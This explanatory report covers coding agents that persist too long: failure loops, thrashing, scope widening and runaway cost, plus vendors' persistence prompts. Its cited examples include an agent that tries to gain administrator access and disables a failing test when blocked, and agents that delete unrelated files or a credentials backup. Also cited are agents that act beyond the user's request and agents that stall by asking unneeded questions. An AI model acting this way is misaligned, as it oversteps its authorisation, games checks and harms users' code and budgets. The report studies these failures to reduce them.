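# When coding agents persist too long: repeated fixes, excessive rewriting, widened tasks and runaway cost

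## How a coding agent runs, and what counts as persisting too long

A coding agent uses a language model to do programming work in a real code repository. It reads and edits files and runs commands and tests, often without a person approving each step. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Users mostly want an agent to keep at a task, because one that hands the work back at the first error saves little time. But an agent can persist too long by retrying a fix that has already failed, rewriting code that worked, taking on work nobody asked for, or running up a large bill. Telling useful persistence from harmful persistence requires knowing roughly what happens during a run, and especially what makes it end.

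### The agent cycle

A coding agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command on its own. The harness is an ordinary program that sends the model prompts, carries out its requests and controls whether it continues. The model makes each request by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies an action, such as reading a file. The harness then returns the result to the model.

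Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a short example, in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts:

1. The model requests a test run. The harness runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of its test file, and the harness returns both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second test run. All three tests pass.
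4. The model writes a message telling the user that it has fixed the bug. The message contains no tool call, so the run ends.

Each of the first three steps is a turn, one round in which the model requests tool calls and receives their results. The agent cycle is the normal repetition of turns, and the trajectory is the full record of reasoning, actions and results on one task. Vendors count turns differently, which makes their documents hard to compare. In Anthropic's example, the closing message is a fourth turn. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the end of the agent's reply. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the word the same way. A turn in this larger sense can contain hundreds of tool calls.

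Bolin also explains that the harness sends the prompt as text, which the service running the model translates into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model replies with new tokens, and the service translates them back into text. After each tool call, the harness appends the result to the existing prompt and sends the whole thing again. The prompt therefore grows with every turn, and the cost of a turn tends to grow with it. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (input and output together) for one request, which limits this growth.

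When a conversation nears that maximum, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. For example, if a user wrote "leave the database schema alone" in the first message, that sentence may no longer be in the model's context later in the run. The record of a fix that the agent tried and abandoned can presumably be lost in the same way.

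Some harnesses also let an agent start subagents. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that a subagent works on a delegated task in its own context window and returns only a summary. This keeps the main conversation short, but a person watching that conversation does not see the subagent's individual tool calls, even if the subagent is repeating itself.

### What ends a run

The run in the example ended because the model's last output contained no tool call. Runs in both Claude Code and Codex normally end this way, and nothing in the mechanism checks the work. The last message may be a report of a successful fix or, as Bolin notes, a question for the user. Either way, the harness returns control to the user. By default, the model decides when to stop, but only in the sense that the run continues as long as the model keeps requesting tools. According to Anthropic's glossary, unless the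 user supplies a check, such as a test suite or a build, only the agent decides that it has finished.

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of thirteen open-source coding agents and found that in most of them the model selects the next action, and the standard cycle ends on a completion signal or an exhausted budget. But Agentless, one of the thirteen, runs a fixed sequence of scripts, so the model cannot choose to continue. In Aider, also one of the thirteen, the user starts each round of edits, and the harness feeds test errors back to the model only a limited number of times. A person can also usually interrupt a run, and many harnesses can cap turns or spending.

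When the model itself decides whether to stop, it relies on the evidence in its context window, which can be poor. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied how this affects stopping by saving the code after every step of each run and later testing each version against the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never sees. Agents commonly kept working long after they had produced the first correct version. They spent most of the extra steps running tests and reading files, and in a small share of runs they broke the correct fix and never restored it.

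### When continuing becomes over-persistence

A coding agent over-persists when it keeps working after more work of the same kind is no longer worth its cost or no longer within the request. Either condition is enough, so an agent can over-persist by doing useful, inexpensive work it had no permission to do, or by following its instructions after the work has stopped being worth its cost.

The words "of the same kind" matter because an agent that has exhausted one approach may still do well to try a different one, or to ask. Whether an agent persisted too long should be judged by the evidence it had at the time, not by hindsight. In the runs that Cim and colleagues studied, every step after the first correct patch was unnecessary for passing the benchmark, but the agent could not know that during the run, and Cim and colleagues themselves say that some checking is necessary. Running the test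 suite once after an edit is clearly justified by this standard, but running it a sixth time on unchanged code, after five identical passes, probably isn't.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, offer a stricter version of this idea. They take repair tasks that an agent could solve, plant a fault in the environment, and mark the step at which the agent's tool results are enough to identify the kind of fault. In one run, the source folder belonged to the administrator account and was read-only. By the fifth step, the agent had tried to edit the source and been refused, checked who owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. Only someone with higher privileges could help, but the agent retried the write, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out.

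For faults that only outside help can clear, Chen and colleagues define over-persistence as continuing with fruitless commands, or turning to unsafe workarounds, after the agent has sufficient evidence of the fault. A first error is not sufficient; if a package is missing, for example, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it. Under their standard, an agent that can still edit the code but cannot run the tests should finish the edit and report that it could not verify it.

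This definition draws a clear line, but it depends on the experimenters having planted the fault and knowing in advance what would reveal it. Most stuck runs are less clear. The bug may just be hard, and no single observation proves that another hour would be wasted. The broader definition covers those runs too, but leaves more to judgement.

### Four forms, and the cases that resemble them

A failure loop is the repetition of the same or nearly the same action without new information or progress. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents and how to get them back on course, gives examples including repeated tool calls, failed attempts to fix syntax errors the agent introduced, and endless edits to resolve a merge conflict. The repetition need not be literal. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes agents that settle on a wrong diagnosis and then apply one repair after another, each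 plausible by itself but aimed at the wrong cause. This pattern is easy to miss because the text of the edits changes while the underlying idea stays the same.

An agent can learn something by rerunning a flaky test, meaning one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code. A mixture of passes and failures shows that the test is unreliable and that the last edit may not be to blame. These reruns look just like a failure loop, because the agent repeats the same command with no edit in between. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how agents work rather than whether they succeed, exempts reruns that serve as intended validation. The exemption no longer applies if the agent knows that the test is flaky and keeps rerunning it in the hope of a pass, which is a failure loop.

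Thrashing means making many different changes, often undoing earlier ones, without getting closer to the goal. Suppose a test fails because of a wrong time zone. The agent swaps the date library, reverts that, adds a conversion step, moves the step to another module, then brings the new library back. No two actions are quite alike, so a search for repeated commands would find little. *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants inside a code editor, lists thrashing next to syntax-error loops as a sign that a model handles debugging feedback badly. (The word has a second use in this field, for a context window that fills up again as soon as the harness has summarised it. That is a different problem.)

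A large refactor that the user requested can look alarming in the same way. The agent touches dozens of files, and tests that passed an hour ago now fail, because moving a function breaks its callers until the agent updates them. Direction, rather than the size of the change, distinguishes the two cases. A refactor has a stated end point and a shrinking list of what remains, whereas a thrashing agent could not produce such a list, or would produce a different one every few turns.

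Scope widening is doing work beyond what the user asked for or authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that deletes unrelated files, wipes an old backup of credentials, or rewrites configuration the user never mentioned. It treats these as problems of authorisation rather than ability, which seems right because the extra work may be competent and the tests may all pass. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of real sessions between developers and agents, describes two common forms. The agent may treat a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or change the architecture, or treat a question about the code as permission to edit it. The second form fits a little awkwardly under "persisting too long", since the agent oversteps with its first edit, but it belongs here because the agent still carried on past the end of the request.

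An agent sometimes has to edit a second file to complete a fix, and this does not widen the task. For example, the bug behind a failing login test may be in a shared helper function, or a corrected function may now need an extra argument from its callers. A workable test is whether the fix would fail without the extra change. Renaming the helper's variables would widen the task, because the fix works without it. If the user said to change only auth.ts, however, the agent should explain why the fix requires another edit and ask before making it.

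Some cases are still unclear. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) define overeagerness by what a reasonable user would expect, and they had their automated judge flag verdicts close to the boundary of the user's mandate.

Runaway cost is spending that the person paying neither intended nor noticed in time. It often follows from a failure loop or thrashing, but it can also happen when every turn does some good. Anthropic notes that a run without limits is fine for a well-scoped task but can go on for a long time when the request is open-ended, as in "improve this codebase".

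A team might plan an overnight migration of a large codebase, estimate the expense beforehand and have somebody watch the account. It may spend more than the careless user did without anything having gone wrong. Similarly, He and colleagues treat a long run as a defect only where the task did not call for one. The trajectory alone cannot show runaway cost, because that depends partly on what the payer expected and when they found out about the expense.

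### Stopping too early

The opposite failure is the premature stop, in which the agent hands back unfinished work that it could have completed. For example, an agent stops prematurely if it gives up after one network error when a retry would have succeeded. Stopping because only the user can grant access to a folder doesn't count, since the agent couldn't have completed the work without that access.

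A rule that reduces over-persistence can easily produce more premature stops. Suppose a harness ends every run after three failed test runs. One agent was on the wrong track and would have gone on failing all afternoon; the rule saves that money. Another had narrowed the fault down and would have fixed it on the fourth try, and the rule ends that run too. Raising the limit to ten rescues the second run and pays for seven more failures in the first. At the moment the rule has to act, the two trajectories may look much the same. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) describes this cost directly: abandoning runs that a monitor scores as unpromising saves tokens, but it forfeits the runs that would have succeeded late. (One can instead spend the remaining budget on a fresh attempt, which is a different bet.)

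Chen and colleagues saw both effects in one experiment. They gave agents a tool for handing a blocked task to a human and told them when to use it. Over-persistence fell sharply, but in a few runs with a temporary fault, the agent used the tool and returned an empty patch, although the test environment would have recovered after a second failed call.

A rule that acts on better evidence can improve one side of the trade-off without worsening the other. In a further test with a single model, Chen and colleagues had the harness send a reminder only when a combination of errors suggested that the task was blocked, such as a refused edit, a folder owned by the administrator and a failed attempt to change its permissions. The model handed over more of the blocked tasks, and its success on unblocked ones stayed about the same. A rule that only counts attempts doesn't use such evidence. Neither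 does a persistence instruction, the prompt text that tells an agent to keep working and not hand back to the user early. It discourages stopping in every run, including those in which stopping would be right.

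## From complaints of laziness in 2023 to instructions to keep going

Coding agents were already repeating themselves before users began complaining in 2023 that models were lazy. Still, a common explanation for why agents persist too long is that vendors responded to those complaints by telling models to keep going, and the models then kept going too long. Good evidence supports parts of this explanation.

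### AutoGPT's loops

According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program, on 30 March 2023. A user gives it a goal, and it uses OpenAI's models to split the goal into subtasks and work through them without a person prompting each step. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes a cycle much like that of a current coding agent. The cycle includes a second model call that can criticise the chosen action.

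This self-criticism did not reliably prevent failure loops. In a run logged on the blog Thought Eddies, AutoGPT had to find a simple, healthy recipe and save it to a file. After its browsing command reported that the text of a recipe website contained no such recipe, the agent searched the same site a few more times. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who wanted a publicity campaign for a nonprofit wrote that the agent repeated its research or brainstorming step more than 20 times in a row.

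Two anecdotes about errands show that an agent can get stuck in a failure loop without the persistence instructions that OpenAI published in 2025, though they are too few to establish how common the problem was. These agents still had something making them continue, because AutoGPT's design already kept a run going without a person.

### The complaints about GPT-4 Turbo

In late 2023, users began to complain about unfinished work, with many of the complaints about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released that November. When asked for code, it often replaced part of what the user needed with a comment such as "implement method here". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said that the model could still do these tasks but was leaving the work to users, CIO Dive reported.

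Users called this laziness. It resembles a premature stop, but most of these users were chatting with a model and got one incomplete answer, rather than running an agent over many turns.

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in a post from ChatGPT's account on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour was not intentional, and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable quotes, OpenAI said it did not think the model had changed itself. It suggested that only some prompts might be giving worse results, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice.

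OpenAI conceded that it had a problem but did not measure how large it was. Earlier research made a decline between versions plausible. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the June version made more formatting mistakes in code and followed user instructions less well, but its tests predate GPT-4 Turbo. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentioned another hypothesis, that OpenAI had distilled the Turbo model (trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one) to save money, and that the model had lost some coding ability in the process.

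OpenAI released a new version, gpt-4-0125-preview, on 25 January 2024. In OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), the company wrote that this model completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The announcement gave no measurements for this and did not explain what had changed. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*

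### Aider's laziness benchmark

The developer of Aider, an open-source coding agent, built a test for the problem and described it in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. Aider already had a benchmark of 133 small Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only the two or three with the most code, so the new benchmark used large files. A script searched nine popular Python repositories for long methods (functions that belong to a class) that could be moved out of their class with few other changes, and it found 89.

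Each task asks the model to turn one of these methods into a standalone function and update the calls to it. This is close to cutting and pasting, so if most of the function is missing, the likeliest reason is that the model left it out, not that the problem was too hard. An automatic check requires four things:

- The edited file is still valid Python.
- The new function exists outside the class.
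- The function is about as long as the original method, counting pieces of actual code and ignoring comments.
- The class is still there and has shrunk by about the same amount.

The November version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks when it wrote its edits in Aider's older format, which gives a block of existing code and its replacement. It passed 61% when it wrote them as unified diffs, a common format that marks each added or removed line. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, hence the "3X" in the title.

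The pass rate is a rough measure of laziness. With the older format, the model failed about 71 tasks but wrote lazy comments in only 12, so many of the failures probably had another cause, such as an edit that produced invalid code. The number of lazy comments is closer to what users complained about, but it is small.

Aider also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which passed 26% of the tasks with the older format and 59% with unified diffs. These scores look similar to Turbo's, but 28% of the files were too large for the older model's context window. On tasks whose files fit, it passed roughly 36% and 82%. That gives some support to users who thought Turbo was worse, although the smaller files may have been easier.

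Users had been sharing prompts meant to make the model less lazy, such as telling it that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. When Aider added these claims, scores fell in both formats. Aider also tried prompts about being tireless and diligent, but unified diffs worked much better. Its explanation is that a diff is normally input for a program, so the model is less likely to leave the informal notes it might write to a person.

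Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported that OpenAI's January update scored higher on this benchmark than the November model with the older edit format but lower with unified diffs, and judged it lazier overall. The next version scored only 34%, and Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) called it the laziest of the Turbo models by a significant margin. That version scored 62% on the 133 small exercises, against 63–66% for earlier GPT-4 models, so the problem would barely have shown up on a standard coding test.

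This is one benchmark run through one tool, and OpenAI may have improved cases that it doesn't cover. But some users remained unhappy. One posted Aider's January result on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, under the title *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*. The user had decided against buying Cursor licences for a whole team because it would have meant using the Turbo models.

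### The winter break hypothesis

OpenAI said it had not updated the model since 11 November, so some users wondered whether the time of year was the cause. ChatGPT's system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message, included the current date. Perhaps the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December and was imitating them.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this in December 2023 by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt with either a May or a December date. He reported that the December answers were shorter by a statistically significant amount. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* put the difference at 5%.

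Attempts to repeat the test gave conflicting results. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported that Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, had pointed out that the lengths of the answers did not follow the normal distribution that some common significance tests assume. Science Times (2023) quotes him as still unable to reproduce the effect with a sample of 240. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* said that others had independently reproduced Lynch's result, though it still called the result inconclusive. Matei Zaharia, who had helped compare the March and June models, told CIO Dive that the training text from December might be less detailed, but that the difference was small enough to be chance.

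Later experiments make a seasonal cause look less likely. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine models the same questions with every date in 2024. The date changed the scores, but on multiple-choice questions the scores showed no consistent trend over the year, and a date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. If models generally did less work in December, some shared pattern should probably have appeared. But the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were complete, and it did not include GPT-4 Turbo.

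In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) also found that switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed the length of answers by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. Some answers grew and others shrank, so these figures are not directly comparable with Lynch's average. They do suggest that a real difference between answers to a May prompt and a December prompt could have nothing to do with winter.

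The hypothesis also wouldn't explain much. An answer that is 5% shorter is a much smaller problem than a function with no body, and Mollick had already posted about laziness in November.

### The GPT-4.1 guide

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends putting three reminders in every agent's prompt. The first, on persistence, tells the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and to end its turn only when it is sure that the problem is solved. (OpenAI uses "turn" here to mean everything up to the final reply.) The second tells the model to use its tools to look things up instead of guessing. The third, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

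OpenAI says the persistence reminder stops the model from "prematurely yielding control back to the user". A chat model normally answers and then waits for a person to reply. When an agent does this, the run ends because its answer contains no tool call. A longer sample prompt in the guide tells the model that if it says it is going to make a tool call, it must make the call rather than end its turn.

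The guide also includes the start of a run with the longer prompt. The user's bug report is little more than the misspelled word "Typerror". The model replies that this is too vague to start debugging and lists the information it needs. In the same response, it says it will search for clues and requests a listing of the project folder. A chatbot would probably have stopped after listing what it needed and waited for the user.

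OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". In this benchmark, a model fixes real issues from open-source repositories and hidden tests grade the result. The guide does not specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. OpenAI gives its best result as 55%. If that was the score with the reminders, the score without them was about 35% for a gain in percentage points or about 46% for a relative gain.

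The gain is large on either reading, but it doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. OpenAI separately reports that prompting the model to plan raised the pass rate by 4%, again without specifying the unit. Subtracting this from 20 would not give the effect of the other two reminders, because the reminders may work partly through one another. For example, a model that keeps going has more opportunities to plan. The score also doesn't measure what the extra successes cost or whether the agent made changes nobody had asked for.

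### Whether the complaints led to the instructions

OpenAI said its January 2024 model was meant to reduce the laziness that users had complained about in 2023. It does not link those complaints to the persistence reminder. When OpenAI introduces the reminder, it mentions only the problem of yielding too early, and it compares GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, not with the Turbo models. OpenAI gives the same explanation in its *Model guidance*, where it advises developers who switch to GPT-4.1 to add persistence rules "where needed" and test the effect. The idea that the complaints led to the reminder is therefore an inference from the order of events and the similarity between the two problems.

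It is reasonable to infer that the complaints of laziness led to the instructions to keep going, but the inference is weak. OpenAI described laziness as the model not completing a task, which could mean either omitting a function or abandoning a run. But more than a year passed between the January update and the guide, and the remedies differed. Aider had found that prompts about diligence did little for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, so telling the model to persist may simply have become more useful.

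Benchmarks are another possible explanation for the reminders, and the guide itself supports it better. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that stops to ask a question gets no answer and no credit. The benchmark doesn't subtract anything for tokens or time, so carrying on can only help the agent's score, however small the chance of success. OpenAI wrote the longer sample prompt for this benchmark, and in it tells the model about the hidden tests and warns it not to stop just because the visible ones pass. The company also cites the higher score as its reason for recommending the reminders.

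Demand for unattended work probably mattered too. The sample prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem autonomously before coming back to the user. AutoGPT was promoted as doing much the same in March 2023, months before anyone complained about GPT-4 Turbo, so vendors did not need those complaints to see the appeal of an agent that keeps working. This explanation and the one about benchmarks could both be true, and the guide doesn't show how much each contributed.

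In its sample prompt, OpenAI tells the model that it already has everything it needs and that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. OpenAI could say this about a benchmark whose tasks have known solutions. But it also writes that the general pattern of the prompt can be used for any agentic task, and in an ordinary repository the claim may be false. For example, an agent facing the read-only source folder that Chen, Zhao and colleagues planted would be under instructions never to stop without a solution, even though it could not reach one without outside help.

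## Writing an instruction that says both when to continue and when to stop

OpenAI's later guides keep the GPT-4.1 reminder and add instructions on what the agent should do when a request is unclear, what it may change and when it should hand the work back. Each version also corrects for the tendencies of a particular model, so the guidance has not become steadily more cautious.

### Uncertainty and questions to the user

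OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, for the model released in August 2025, has a stricter persistence instruction than the GPT-4.1 reminder. It tells the model never to hand the task back because of uncertainty and not to ask the user to confirm assumptions. The model should act on the most reasonable assumption and document it for the user afterwards. OpenAI's reason is that the model "can always adjust later". This is true of most edits to files under version control, but not of actions such as deleting a database.

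OpenAI offers this persistence instruction to developers who want more autonomy, and the *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* recommends it when the model is too deferential. In the main guide, OpenAI also advises developers to say when the agent may hand control back to the user, and to set a different threshold for each tool for how much doubt the agent needs before it asks. For example, the agent should ask at a much lower level of doubt before deleting a file than before searching for one. Developers who copy only the persistence instruction leave these thresholds out.

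OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) encourages persistence more strongly. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.1 could end long tasks early, and its suggested prompt tells the model to be "extremely biased for action". If a directive is somewhat ambiguous, the model should make the change anyway. If the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, it should also do x. But a developer who asks "should we drop the old customer table?" may only want an opinion, so the prompt comes close to telling the model to widen the task.

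OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives a more measured sample prompt, which tells the model to ask when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. The guide also advises developers to keep words such as "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions, and to write decision rules for matters of judgement, including when to ask and when to keep iterating. By that standard, the GPT-5 instruction to "never stop or hand back" should have been a decision rule.

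OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still tells the model to make assumptions and carry on, but the assumptions have to be reversible and the model has to state them. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the agent ask the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, so the whole run no longer has to wait for a reply.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model sometimes ends a long task by describing its next step or asking permission for something the user already requested. Anthropic recommends a prompt that begins by telling the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions during the task. Anthropic says this opening accounts for much of the prompt's effect, but warns that the prompt may also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

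The same prompt makes an exception, contrary to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.1, when the user is asking a question, describing a problem or thinking out loud. The agent should then report its findings and stop without applying a fix. This seems the better default for code, since asking for a fix is easier than finding and undoing unwanted edits.

Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists approvals and finishing long tasks among the areas where Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models, so a team that switches should retest the wording of its instructions.

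### Scope and authorisation

Under OpenAI's wording for GPT-6.2, the model should not stop while the task is incomplete or while there is an "authorized next step" within the scope of the task. The agent therefore needs permission to take a step, even if the step would help.

OpenAI's examples of what such an agent might do by itself include making a separate working copy of the repository, resolving merge conflicts and opening a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review). A team might not want all of these, so the word "authorized" is of little use unless the developer also writes down what the agent may do.

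Anthropic's second addition to the Fable 5.1 prompt limits the agent's work to the user's request or a plan the user approved. If the agent notices something else worth doing, it should suggest that at the end. If one part of the task is blocked, Anthropic wants the agent to finish every other part and say exactly what it left out and why. Without this instruction, a blocked step often leaves an agent with two bad choices: abandoning the whole task or forcing its way through.

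An agent that is stuck is at particular risk of resorting to unsafe workarounds. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' read-only folder example, the agent tried them only after ordinary methods had failed. One of Anthropic's sample prompts addresses this risk by telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, and not to bypass safety checks or discard unfamiliar files to get around an obstacle.

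Cursor, the code editor, tested GPT-5 before the model's release and found that it sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps, which slowed down longer tasks. OpenAI reports that Cursor then told the model it could be proactive because the user would see its edits as proposed changes and could reject them. This is a good reason for an agent to go ahead without asking, but only where it is true. In a harness that deploys each edit automatically, the same statement would be false and could cause real damage.

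### Conditions for stopping

The GPT-5 guide also has prompts to make the model less eager. One of them, on gathering context, tells the model to stop searching once it can name the exact content to change, or when about 70% of the top results point to the same area. If the results conflict, it may run one more batch of searches and must then proceed. After that, it should search again only if a check fails or a new unknown turns up.

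A stricter version allows at most two tool calls. If the model needs more time, it should give the user its findings and open questions, and can continue if the user agrees. OpenAI recommends pairing such a limit with permission to answer even if the answer "might not be fully correct". Otherwise the model would have to stop searching and still be certain of its answer.

These rules set when an agent should stop searching, which is only the first part of most coding tasks. Neither covers what the agent should do once it has found the right file and its third fix has failed. The persistence instruction covers that stage, but like the GPT-4.1 reminder, it lets the model stop only when it is sure the problem is solved.

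OpenAI also prints the prompts it used for two benchmarks, which differ sharply in how long they let the model work. The SWE-bench Verified prompt allows unlimited tool calls because the user is "very patient", and requires the model to be completely certain before it stops. The prompt for Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, keeps the persistence instruction but warns of a time limit and tells the model to ignore unrelated bugs. A developer who copies either prompt also adopts its assumption about how much the user minds waiting.

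OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guidance suggests a prompt outline that ends with stop rules, which should cover when to retry, fall back on another method, abstain, ask or stop. One example tells the model to check after every result whether it can answer the user's core request, and to answer if it can. OpenAI adds that saving tool calls should not take priority over correctness. Most of its examples of stopping concern search and customer service. For code, OpenAI asks the agent to run the most relevant tests and, if it can't, to explain why and describe the next best check.

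For GPT-6.2, OpenAI gives four reasons to stop and consult the user:

- The scope of the task has changed significantly.
- The agent is "concretely blocked".
- The user needs to make a decision.
- The next action is irreversible or destructive.

Anthropic's list for Fable 5.1 is shorter but similar. The agent ends its run when the task is complete or when it needs something only the user can provide, and it stops for destructive actions and real changes of scope.

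Both lists work well for the read-only folder, where the agent needs someone else's permission, but less well for a hard bug. An agent whose last five fixes failed can always edit the file again, so it is not concretely blocked, and it doesn't need anything that only the user has. Anthropic tells the model to retry after errors before ending its run and sets no limit on retries. An agent could follow either vendor's text exactly and still end up in a failure loop.

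### When asking for thoroughness causes repetition

Cursor's existing prompt caused a second problem with GPT-5 by telling it to "be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. Older models had needed this instruction, but GPT-5 already gathered a lot of context by default. OpenAI reports that on smaller tasks, the prompt often made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it already had.

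The prompt section was called "maximize_context_understanding". Cursor removed "maximize_" and softened the language about thoroughness. The new version tells the model to gather more information if it has made an edit that may only partly satisfy the request and it isn't confident. It also tells the model to avoid asking for help if it can find the answer itself. So Cursor still asked for persistence, but only when the model had a reason to doubt its work.

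OpenAI says the model then made better decisions about when to search and remained highly autonomous. It gives no figures, and because Cursor changed several phrases together, we can't tell which one mattered. But other guidance supports the general point. OpenAI lists prompts that encourage thoroughness over decisiveness as a common cause of excess tool calls in GPT-5. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 checks its work well by default, and advises deleting verification instructions left over from prompts for earlier models because they can make it check too much.

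Developers may be able to delete old instructions with little loss in performance. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This doesn't show that the removed text was making agents persist too long, and a coding score could easily fail to reflect a change in scope or cost.

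Some over-persistence may come from the effort setting rather than the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers choose an effort level, which affects how much the model thinks. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) says it also affects how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. OpenAI recommends lowering the equivalent setting for GPT-5 to reduce exploration. If an agent searches too much on easy tasks, it makes sense to try lowering the effort level before adding another rule to the prompt.

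### Limits on attempts

Several published rules use a number. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI suggests a limit of two tool calls per request "unless new information makes more strictly necessary". The exception is sensible because a failure loop, by definition, brings no new information, so the limit still applies there. But the exception also makes the limit much less strict, since the model decides what counts as new.

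When an agent is repairing code, it is more useful to limit attempts than tool calls. An attempt is an edit intended to fix the problem, followed by a test of that edit. Even a simple fix usually takes three tool calls, to read the file, edit it and run the test, so a limit of two calls would end the run before the agent had tested anything.

OpenAI's Terminal-Bench prompt comes closer to this. It covers pre-commit, a tool that checks code before the developer saves it to the project's history. If pre-commit still doesn't work "after a few retries", the model should tell the user that the pre-commit setup is broken. The rule identifies one kind of failure and specifies what to do next, though "a few" leaves the number of retries to the model.

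Similar rules for two products appear in texts that circulate as leaked system prompts. Cursor's agent supposedly gets three attempts at fixing linter errors in one file (a linter is a program that looks for likely mistakes in code). Devin, Cognition's coding agent, supposedly asks for help when the project's automatic build and tests keep failing. The wording, date and origin of both rules are unverified, so they illustrate what an attempt limit can look like but are not evidence of what either product does. The Cursor rule also wouldn't limit total attempts, because an agent could make three in each of ten files.

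### Why a rule in a prompt can fail

A prompt can influence an agent but cannot force it to stop. Anthropic says that a prompt forbidding payments guides the model but "doesn't enforce anything", so a person should still approve each call that can move money. An attempt limit in a prompt isn't enforced either, and it can fail in at least three ways.

First, a stopping rule can conflict with another instruction. Suppose a developer adds "stop after three failed attempts" to a prompt that already says never to stop when uncertain. If the agent is uncertain after the third failure, the prompt tells it both to stop and to continue. OpenAI says that GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile such contradictions, so a badly placed stopping rule could raise the cost of a run. In rare cases, GPT-5 has filled a tool call with a long string of repeated garbage, and OpenAI says it always traced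 this to a contradiction between sections of the prompt.

Conflicting instructions are easy to miss because each looks reasonable alone. The GPT-5.1 guide includes a flawed prompt for an event-planning agent. One paragraph tells the agent to assume missing details such as the number of guests and proceed, and the next tells it to pause and ask if that number is missing. In tests, the agent sometimes refused to propose a plan without asking more questions. OpenAI recommends giving the model the prompt and a few logs of failures, asking which lines caused them, and then asking in a separate request for small corrections to the prompt.

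Second, the model may lose count. A harness doesn't normally number an agent's attempts, so the model has to count them from its trajectory and decide what qualifies as an attempt. An agent that changes a timeout from 10 seconds to 20 and then to 30 might count this as one attempt, while the user sees three failures. None of the vendors' guides measures how often this happens, so it is a reason for caution rather than an established defect. A simple precaution is to define an attempt and have the agent record each one in a file. Anthropic recommends progress notes and a structured list of test results for long tasks, but doesn't test them as a way of counting attempts.

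Third, the harness may drop earlier attempts when it summarises the conversation. The agent would then have its limit of three attempts but no record of having used two. Anthropic recommends that the summary keep any problems encountered, the approaches the agent tried or set aside and why, and the exact wording of anything the user ruled out. Anthropic's compaction service already does this, but a developer whose harness writes its own summaries has to ask for it.

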